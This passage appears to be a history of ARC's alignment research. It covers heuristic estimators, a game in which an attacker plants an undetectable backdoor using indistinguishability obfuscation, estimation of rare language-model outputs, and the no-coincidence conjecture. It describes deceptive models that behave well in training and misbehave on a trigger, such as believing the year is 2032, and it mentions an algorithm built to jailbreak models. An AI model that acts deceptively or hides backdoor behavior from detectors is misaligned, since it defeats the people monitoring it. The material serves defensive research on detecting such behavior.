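Surprise accounting needs an estimator that can calculate how likely a behavior is given an explanation, and ARC still had no general one. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano and colleagues added to the properties ARC had listed in 2022. They argued that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could use the prediction to improve its estimate.

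They wrote the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π as G(Y | Π). In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no arguments, the estimator counts each of the 20 digits as 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs for all 20 digits, the estimate is the exact answer, 78.

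Christiano and colleagues proposed two conditions. Iterated estimation applies to any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Suppose the estimator has the proof for √101 but not the one for √102, and must predict what its estimate will be once it has both. It should give 90.5, its current estimate. The later estimate will be 90, but the first proof doesn't show which way the estimate will move. Ordinary probability has the same rule, the law of iterated expectations, for a person who expects to learn more later.

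The other condition, error orthogonality, applies to any two quantities X and Y, and to sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both contained in Π:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Here Y − G(Y | Π) is the error in the estimate of Y. The condition requires that the estimate of X not help predict this error. If it did, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve the estimate of Y.

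The digit example shows why the sets have to be nested in this way. Let X be the digit for √101, and suppose that the estimates of X and Y use no arguments, while the outer estimator has the proof that X is 5. Its estimate of the error in Y is 90.5 − 90 = 0.5, which it multiplies by the uninformed estimate of X, 4.5, to get 2.25 rather than 0. Someone with more information can always find errors in a less informed estimate, so this isn't a fault in the estimator.

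These conditions gave little help in finding an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognizes any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and returns G(Y | Π′), which would show nothing about how well the estimator reasons. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether this trick would still work if the estimator also had to respect proofs. Both conditions also concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so they don't determine its answer to any simple problem.

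### The analogy with regression

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that anyone could check from outside. They replaced the outer estimator with a real average, E, over many similar problems. Let X be some quantity that is quick to calculate and might help to predict Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0.

Linear regression, which fits Y with a weighted sum of predictors, always satisfies this for its own predictors. If the remaining errors were correlated with a predictor, changing that predictor's weight would give a better fit. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, and its errors are uncorrelated with its own values. But its error is always 2c₁, so it isn't c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ makes it exact.

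The analogy suggests a way to combine several arguments. The estimator computes an estimate from each argument separately, then uses regression over a set of similar problems to weight these estimates. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems too hard to solve exactly.

One was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean 0 and known covariances. Multiplication was the hard part of ARC's earlier work on arithmetic circuits, and this problem isolates it. The exact answer adds up one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. With four variables there are three terms:

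Cov(1,2)Cov(3,4) + Cov(1,3)Cov(2,4) + Cov(1,4)Cov(2,3)

Twenty variables can be paired up in about 655 million ways. An argument picks out a set of pairings, possibly a very large one, whose terms a program can add up quickly.

Combining two arguments by regression requires computing how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting these is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Their proof turns any puzzle of a standard type into two sets of pairings that share exactly one pairing for each solution.

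The proof rules out only weighted sums, but they conjectured that no fast method could combine the arguments accurately. An approximate method works if the arguments don't overlap too much. It samples pairings from one set and checks how many also belong to the other. But this method can take exponentially long if two enormous sets differ by a single pairing.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Treating different choices as independent gives three simple estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals, and the overall total. Regression can easily combine these, but it can give a negative estimate for a table of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive.

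For example, the table with rows (20, 1) and (1, 1) has a permanent of 21. The row and column estimates are both exactly 21, while the estimate from the overall total is about 66. For 2 × 2 tables, the regression formula adds the first two, subtracts the third, and adds a half, which gives about −23.6. This formula is the best weighted sum over random tables, but its answer here is absurd even though two of the three estimates are exactly right. Another way of combining the estimates uses multiplication and never goes negative here, but it doesn't meet the definition of accuracy.

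Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to express their principle, and they left open what would be. The paper gives good reasons to reject one definition, but it doesn't provide an estimator or show that iterated estimation would help anyone find one.

They also used the notation to restate mechanistic anomaly detection. If a set of arguments Π explains why a network has low average loss in training, the detector flags any new input on which the loss is low but the estimate given Π is high. This version is more exact than ARC's 2022 description, but using it still requires the missing estimator.

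### The backdoor game

ARC also wanted to know when it is possible to detect a hidden change in behavior, which it could study without defining an explanation. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender that uses a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
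2. Chance picks one input from the distribution, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a method for winning with high probability whatever the attacker does.

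The defender gets a particular input because other researchers had shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can detect by inspecting the model alone. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on it, then create f\* by moving the 1 to another random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with a single 1, and the chance that it outputs 1 on the given input would be the same, so the defender could only guess.

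Christiano and colleagues first assumed that the defender had unlimited computing power. The defender's best chance of winning then depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The best chance is roughly 1 minus a constant times ε times the VC dimension, and never less than one half. The defender can therefore win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

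The defender wins by learning the given function from its outputs on a small random sample of inputs, then predicting its output on the suspicious input. The backdoored function differs from the original on so few inputs that most samples include none of them, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and rejects the input if that prediction differs from the function's actual output.

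### Fast defenders

This method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues next considered defenders that must run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a polynomial-time program can learn any function in a class from examples, the defender can use that program in the same voting method and also run in polynomial time.

The reverse isn't true. Christiano and colleagues described a class of random functions that is trivial to defend but that no fast program can learn from examples. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original. The counterexample is artificial because the functions need access to a huge table of random values that no efficient program could store. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that a practical version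 exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

They proved that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behavior, so that no fast program can determine which of two equivalent circuits was the original. Other researchers constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

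To make f, the attacker obfuscates a circuit that uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random. After learning the trigger x\*, the attacker "punctures" the key, so that it gives the same output as before on every other input but reveals nothing about the output on x\*. To make f\*, the attacker obfuscates a circuit that has the wrong output for x\* written into it and uses the punctured key for every other input.

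A third circuit shows why this fools the defender. It uses the punctured key but has the correct output for x\* written in. It behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It also differs from the backdoored circuit in only one stored bit, and nobody with only the punctured key can tell the right value of that bit from the wrong one. The attacker changes f's output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of input bits. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always catch this, since the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n.

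### Looking at the mechanism

Their last main result concerns decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and branch left or right until they reach a leaf containing the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the steps the tree takes on an input and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the original tree reaches its answer for the trigger in d₁ steps and the backdoored tree in d₂ steps. The trees also disagree on every other input that follows the same two paths. At least one input in 2^(d₁ + d₂) follows both, so if the trees disagree only very rarely, one of the paths must be long. The long path is probably the backdoored tree's, because few random inputs follow long paths in the original tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million goes 30 steps or more.

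This defense takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no random samples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many. Christiano and colleagues called a defense mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its answer, as this one does. The result was the closest ARC had come to showing that looking inside a function can work better than studying its outputs, although decision trees are much easier to read than neural networks.

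The approach needs care even for slightly more complicated functions, such as logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that evades a natural check, which is to flag any combination of inputs to a gate that would rarely occur. The original formula outputs 1 if the last two input bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 if all the bits except the last are 1, so the two disagree on only one input. An attacker can write the backdoored formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, and the check then flags nothing when the trigger arrives. In a plainer version, one part would output 1 on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A defender would therefore have to rewrite the formula in a plainer form before checking it, and nobody has a general method for doing so.

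### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment. In the analogy, the distribution of inputs represents the training data, f represents a model that always cooperates, and f\* represents a deceptive model that behaves the same way in training. The trigger represents an input that leads the deceptive model to conclude it is no longer in training. Hilton (2024) explained in an October talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, that methods such as RLHF are good at improving a model's average behavior on its training distribution but give no good guarantee about its worst-case behavior.

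It also makes sense for the defender to see a particular input, because people can monitor a deployed model as it runs. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is flawed because their attacker has to use a randomly chosen trigger, while a deceptive model could misbehave on whichever inputs its architecture and training make suitable. The voting defense may succeed only because the trigger is random. It also relies on training new models in much the same way as the original, and that kind of training produced the deception. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* therefore says the results shed some light on how to prevent deception, limited by the strength of the analogy.

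Christiano and colleagues thought mechanistic defenses were more promising. If a detector could find the part of a model that determines whether the model is in training, it should also be able to catch a deceptive model, since that part would behave differently on the trigger. But decision trees were almost the only example they had of such a defense.

The result about circuits is relevant to Christiano's worry in 2022 that two mechanisms might be different but impossible for any fast program to tell apart. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit like the attacker's, but it could well produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense, and trained networks are already hard to reverse-engineer. However, people who train a model have more information than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can follow the whole process. In the circuit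 example, anyone with the original key could find the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues hoped that others would study versions of the game in which the defender knows how the attacker made the function. They also left open whether fast defenders can protect circuits with few layers. If they can, these circuits would be a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn.

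### The whole plan in October 2024

In October 2024, ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a diagram of how its projects were meant to fit together. The diagram has intent alignment at the top and two problems below it, and ARC aimed most of its research at one or the other. The first is alignment robustness, which means keeping a model aligned on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The second is ELK, which could help with robustness or improve training directly, by giving the system that rewards the model access to what the model knows.

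ARC's plan was built on heuristic explanations, which it expected to help in two ways. Low probability estimation would help with robustness by estimating how often a model might produce a disastrous output, even if nobody could find an input that caused it. Mechanism distinction would detect when a model had produced a familiar output in an abnormal way, such as by predicting what a deceived person would believe. This was ARC's main hope for ELK, and it could also detect deceptive alignment. The backdoor paper is a small-scale version of one route in this plan, from heuristic explanations through mechanism distinction to robustness.

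Each arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem should help with another. Some problems require solving every subproblem, while others require solving only one. For example, safe distillation is an alternative to mechanistic anomaly detection when people have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An estimator would use an explanation of why the two agree in training, together with the fast model's internal calculations on a new input, to predict what the slow model would have answered. Safe distillation would give people an answer as well as a warning, but they need the trusted model first.

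ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report on ELK. It didn't list the ones it had dropped, but the report had dealt mainly with better training data, imitative generalization and penalties on the reporter, apart from a few ideas related to heuristic explanations. ELK was still in the diagram, but ARC now approached it through heuristic explanations, which it also wanted for other purposes.

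This made the plan more unified but also concentrated the risk, since every route in the diagram starts from heuristic explanations. ARC acknowledged several unsolved problems with these explanations besides measuring their quality. Explaining everything a large model does would probably be too difficult, so ARC needed a training objective that would focus the search on behavior that could lead to catastrophe. It was also unsure what form an explanation should take. A probability distribution over a network's activations was one option, but some explanations may not correspond to any distribution.

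Some weights may have no explanation except that training adjusted them to match an average. For example, a chess program may estimate how many pawns a queen is worth. The rules of chess determine the right value, but there may be no simpler argument for it than playing many games. ARC wanted its definition of an explanation to allow for such cases but had not yet worked out how. By then it had also begun to test low probability estimation on small language models.

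## Estimating the chance of rare outputs, 2024–2025

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in tests. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Ordinary training can't remove the fault either, because gradient descent only corrects errors that occur on the training inputs. Christiano had set this problem aside in 2021, but by October 2024 it was one of the two main problems ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations for.

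The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu wrote in September 2024, defines the problem using a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a program C that returns 1 if an output would cause large-scale harm. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

ARC liked this problem partly because success is easy to judge. The answer is an exactly defined number, whereas ELK depends on informal ideas such as "diamond". But someone still has to write C, and ARC didn't know how. Its default idea was to have a weaker, trusted AI system inspect the stronger one's plans, with plenty of time and the chance to ask questions. The weaker system might miss some dangerous plans and flag some harmless ones. ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability than at defining a useful C, so it worked on the estimation.

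### Why one failure in a billion matters

People run a released model on far more inputs than it was trained on, so a failure that testing never revealed may be almost certain to happen eventually. The inputs may also change after release, and a failure that was very rare in testing may become common, with deceptive alignment as an extreme case.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk that the research organization FAR.AI published that October, gave the example of a model that works out the current year every time it receives an input. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. To find this failure by testing, someone would have to write an input that convinces the model it is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model would notice other details that didn't fit and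 conclude it was being tested.

The usual way to remove such failures is adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers then train on those inputs. This doesn't address failures the red team misses. But the red team's search is a random process with some chance, however small, of finding a failure. ARC wanted to estimate that chance directly and train the model to lower it.

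In the 2032 example, the red team could write articles with the president's name and other details filled in at random. Suppose the model checks three such details, and a random article passes each check one time in a thousand. If the checks are independent, all three pass one time in a billion. A red team that tried 100,000 articles would almost certainly not see the failure, but it would see each check pass about 100 times. If an estimator could find the three checks inside the model and work out what happens when all of them pass, it could multiply the three probabilities. An audience member asked how anyone would think of the right distribution, and Hilton acknowledged that adversarial training has the same difficulty.

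The estimates wouldn't have to be very accurate to expose a deceptive model, because such a model will occasionally mistake a test for a real situation. The Alignment Research Center argued that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to take by accident, so a deceptive model should take them far more often than a benign one, even if both rates are tiny. It also saw a use for the estimates in the vault example, where even a very skilled robber might set off a tampering detector once in a trillion attempts. If people could estimate and reduce that probability, they might get a system that defends its sensors without ever training it on sophisticated tampering.

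### Modeling a network layer by layer

ARC's first approach was to describe the distribution of a network's activations one layer at a time. The simplest version is the covariance propagation of ARC's 2022 paper. Another version describes each layer as a sum of independent features and calculates the next layer's features from the current layer's. Ordinary methods instead learn features from samples, which are unlikely to contain anything catastrophic.

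The Alignment Research Center considered this whole approach fundamentally flawed, and used it mainly because it was easy to explain. Thomas Read found an example of the first flaw. Suppose a network's first layer outputs x together with h(x), where h is a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer recalculates h(x) and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer method cannot describe how h(x) depends on x, so by the second layer it treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

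Modeling all the layers together would avoid this, but Eric Neyman found a problem with that too. A distribution over all of a network's activations might include combinations that no input can produce. If the network checks its own calculations for consistency, the estimate will wrongly include cases where those checks fail. If the distribution includes only possible combinations, it can give a catastrophe a probability above 0 only if some input causes one. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on every input or to output 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and no fast program can tell which. The reasonable estimate is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to possible activations will generally have to answer 0. ARC concluded that estimates might have to come directly from quantities such as means and covariances, even if no distribution has those values.

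Accurately estimating how often an arbitrary fast program outputs 1 is also at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, which most researchers believe no fast algorithm can solve. ARC replied that it only needed estimates good enough to reveal deliberate misbehavior. Its example was a logical formula made of many clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)^C for a formula with C clauses. This estimate is reasonable for a formula chosen at random, but far too low if a training process selected the formula because it is often true. However, the training process must have used some information to select it, and ARC hoped to build up an estimate during training that used the same information.

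### How Wu and Hilton tested the idea

By the time of Xu's post, ARC had already tried some of these ideas on language models, but had not beaten the best sampling methods. Wu and Hilton reported the results in October 2024 in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every token in their vocabulary a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit. The "catastrophe" was the model producing one particular token, such as "tree".

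"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used eight distributions of inputs. One consisted of random hexadecimal characters, another of Python tokens in a sequence ending in a colon, and another of random English words. A fourth began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued with capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position was independent of the others.

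For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens that the model produced with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find these probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The rarest tokens would appear only about four times each in that many runs, so their "true" probabilities are rough. The methods being tested were allowed computation equivalent to about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has roughly an even chance of producing the most common target at least once, and about one chance in 15,000 of producing the rarest.

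Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate. However rare the token is, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned 0, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of other tokens. After this adjustment, a method that always returns 0 amounts to guessing the best constant. They used this constant guess to represent ordinary sampling in the comparison.

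### Drawing inputs that favor the rare token

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare token is much more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces a token on one input in a million, and researchers make just those inputs 10,000 times as likely. The token then appears on about one sample in a hundred. Counting each appearance as 1/10,000 brings the estimate back to about one in a million, and a few thousand samples are enough to make it. In general, each sample x is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one.

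The new distribution is hard to choose. If it concentrates on only a few of the inputs that produce the token, the others get very large weights when they do appear, which makes the estimate very noisy. The sampler therefore has to cover all of these inputs fairly evenly. Hilton contrasted this with adversarial training, where finding one bad input is useful in itself.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of doing this. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token separately. It uses gradients to approximate a score s, which is how much the target's logit would rise, on average, if a given token appeared at a given position. It then multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T) and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Smaller values of T shift the distribution more.

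ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If a model produces the target only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token raises the logit much. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole inputs by the target's logit. It can't calculate the resulting distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it chooses a position at random and uses the gradient there to propose a new token. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk, in the long run, visit each input as often as that distribution specifies. ARC adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had developed to find prompts that make models ignore their safety training.

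### Recombining activations

Both methods need to find inputs that produce the token. The alternative, activation extrapolation, starts with ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Wu and Hilton's simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the token's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It assumes this difference follows a normal distribution and calculates the chance that the difference reaches 0.

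Their main version was quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes as an early test of the presumption of independence. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them into logits.
2. Change to coordinates in which the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening.
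3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model produce the target token. If the activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest way for the token to appear.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of combinations that produce the token.

Hilton compared this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle, and inferring that blue triangles and red circles are also possible. The method gets n² combinations from n runs, so 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion, as many as Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. For each b, the program works out which values of a would produce the token. If the a's are already sorted, it can count the suitable ones quickly, without checking every combination.

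The method works best if a and b are independent and contribute about equally to the token's appearance. Suppose the token has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing because it requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a chance of about one in 32,000. Then 65,536 runs should contain about two of each, and the method can combine them. If the token instead required a one-in-a-billion value of a alone, the samples would almost certainly not include it, and recombining them would not help.

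The method came from a failed attempt to model the logits as normally distributed. Rare outputs depend on extreme logit values, and a normal distribution that fitted the typical values did not fit the extremes. Hilton said the attempt's main benefit was splitting the activations into two parts, so the team kept the split and dropped the normal distribution.

### What the comparison showed

On average, both importance sampling methods had lower losses than QLD, and QLD had a lower loss than Gaussian Logit Difference, which barely beat the best constant guess. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center thought this was because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results varied a lot between the eight distributions.

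The method closest to ARC's ideas did better than ordinary sampling but worse than methods that search for bad inputs. The gap might have been wider if ARC had tried more advanced sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo. It left these out because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

This counts against QLD more than against heuristic arguments in general. QLD treats two quantities as independent, but it uses only the network's last layer and begins by sampling. An audience member at the talk asked in what sense QLD used the model's internals. Hilton answered that the distinction was a little arbitrary, since importance sampling uses gradients, and that the methods ARC hoped to develop would use the intermediate layers much more.

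The ranking also depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, pointed out that the adjustment ax^c + b uses true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure. They repeated the tests with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is 0, so they could score each method's raw estimates. Importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. QLD tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Whitening removes correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so QLD's two parts were probably not independent.

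Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the chance that an activation gets part of the way to producing the token, then the chance that it gets further from there, and so on, and multiplies the results. Under a loss that treats high and low estimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Under a loss that heavily penalizes low estimates, QLD beat the new method. QLD's bias might be acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real danger is usually worse than a false alarm. These results make activation-based methods look better than they did in 2024, though all of them still fit their distributions to samples.

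Wu's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), reported a better result with a small recurrent network trained on a toy task. Gradient descent can't optimize the network's accuracy directly, because a very small change to the weights almost never changes any answers, so standard training minimizes a related quantity, cross-entropy loss. Wu estimated the accuracy by following the distribution of activations through the network, and gradient descent could optimize that estimate. Training on it often gave higher accuracy than standard training. He called this the first compelling empirical example of a deductive estimator beating traditional methods, which suggests that he didn't count the language-model experiments as one.

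### The case for using internals, and its limits

ARC continued mainly because searching for bad inputs can be hopeless even when their probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would return 0, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. If a model misbehaved only on inputs with a certain hash, no red team would find the misbehavior, but someone who could read the model might see the branch that causes it and remove it.

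The two kinds of method could also improve a model in different ways. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since the estimate comes from bad inputs the sampler has found. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations might remove failures for which nobody has found an input.

These arguments concern what a good method could do, and the experiments were far from the cases that worry the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC acknowledged that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, and that real dangers would probably involve long outputs or actions in the world. It also wanted to move beyond inputs with independent tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues later studied rare harmful responses to a fixed prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using importance sampling on whole responses.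 In the discussion after his talk, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle models that produce text over many steps and run other programs as they do so. He said this sounded "scarily ambitious" and was one reason to work on the theory first.

Another reason was that a trained network has a lot of structure, which a method that doesn't sample has to find and use. Hilton's team therefore went back to networks with random weights, which have no such structure. Its first example had a single layer. The inputs come from a normal distribution, the network multiplies them by its weights, and the task is to estimate how often all the outputs are positive at once. The team's algorithm goes through the outputs one at a time, keeping a polynomial approximation to the distribution as it goes.

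The team proved that as computation grows, this algorithm's error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's, and in the team's tests it shrank slightly faster. The comparison counted one term of the polynomial as equal to one sample, although a term takes more computation, so it didn't show how much computation the algorithm needs before it beats sampling. By the time of the talk, Hilton thought the team was close to an algorithm that would beat sampling at estimating the average output of random networks with several layers. He also described a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that such an algorithm should exist for anything random sampling can estimate, provided it can be given advice about hidden structure.

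## The no-coincidence conjecture and the objections of spring 2025

Every version of ARC's plan since 2022 had assumed that when a network does something striking, there is a reason that someone could write down. ARC's main evidence was that mathematicians usually find reasons for the patterns they study. Early in 2025, ARC turned part of this assumption into a precise conjecture that others could try to refute. That spring, a researcher who had recently left ARC published three posts arguing that the plan would probably fail for other reasons.

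### Why mathematicians trust unproved statements

Timothy Gowers had recently asked why his fellow mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved, such as that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) describes his answer. If 3s made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, there ought to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one. It would be especially odd for the reason to have no effect on the first million digits. Without a reason, the extra 3s would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers proposed as a general principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have reasons. The reason for the extra 3s would not have to be a proof, as long as it showed a mathematician why 3 should appear more often.

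Hilton hoped to judge whether a coincidence is outrageous by how long the statement takes to specify, rather than by taste. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 different statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, so there is no need to look for a reason when one of them is.

### The conjecture about circuits

ARC stated its version of the principle for reversible circuits, which are boolean circuits whose gates never lose information, so the output determines the input. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence, which ARC called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

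If n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. For any n, the estimate is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have the property anyway, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten zeros at the end of an input into ten ones. ARC conjectured that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short piece of advice, π, can describe that structure. More exactly, there is a fast program, the checker, that reads a circuit and some advice and either accepts or rejects them, such that:

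- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice that makes the checker accept, and its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

ARC suggested making a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and performs a randomly chosen one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

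Unlike a proof checker, the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose n is 10 and a circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other twenty. Only 1,024 cases matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking the property, so about 37% of such circuits have the property by luck. The checker must accept those, so it has to accept circuits on the basis of the unchanged bits alone, and it will then also accept the 63% that lack the property. The conjecture allows this because very few random circuits leave ten bits unchanged.

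### Why ARC chose this version

ARC's first attempt at stating the conjecture used circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. This failed because deep random circuits often give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. A checker could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if it saw only 1s. The second attempt used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling could no longer settle the question, because the inputs that give all zeros may be too rare to find. But random circuits of this kind still didn't behave like random functions, as researchers believe random reversible circuits do.

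The 99% threshold makes the conjecture much weaker. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, that would mean every logic puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none, which most researchers think is false. ARC believed the weaker form for the same reason Gowers trusted his principle. If a fact about a circuit is too unlikely to be luck, something inside the circuit should explain it.

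ARC thought the conjecture probably could be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. But it thought researchers could realistically find a specific checker that probably works, which would be a step towards the heuristic estimator ARC had wanted since 2022.

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checker either misses some circuit with the property or accepts too many random ones. Neyman noted that a disproof would not need to identify a particular circuit that the checker misses. Hilton added that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, because it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. ARC said that a genuine refutation might make it lose confidence that neural networks can be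 explained in its sense, and change direction. It also worried that a clever checker might satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, in which case it would revise the statement.

Little evidence has appeared since then. Neyman reported that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it, but small circuits are the easiest to understand. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona proved that, given one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms of itself. This makes the choice of 99% less arbitrary but the conjecture no more likely to be true.

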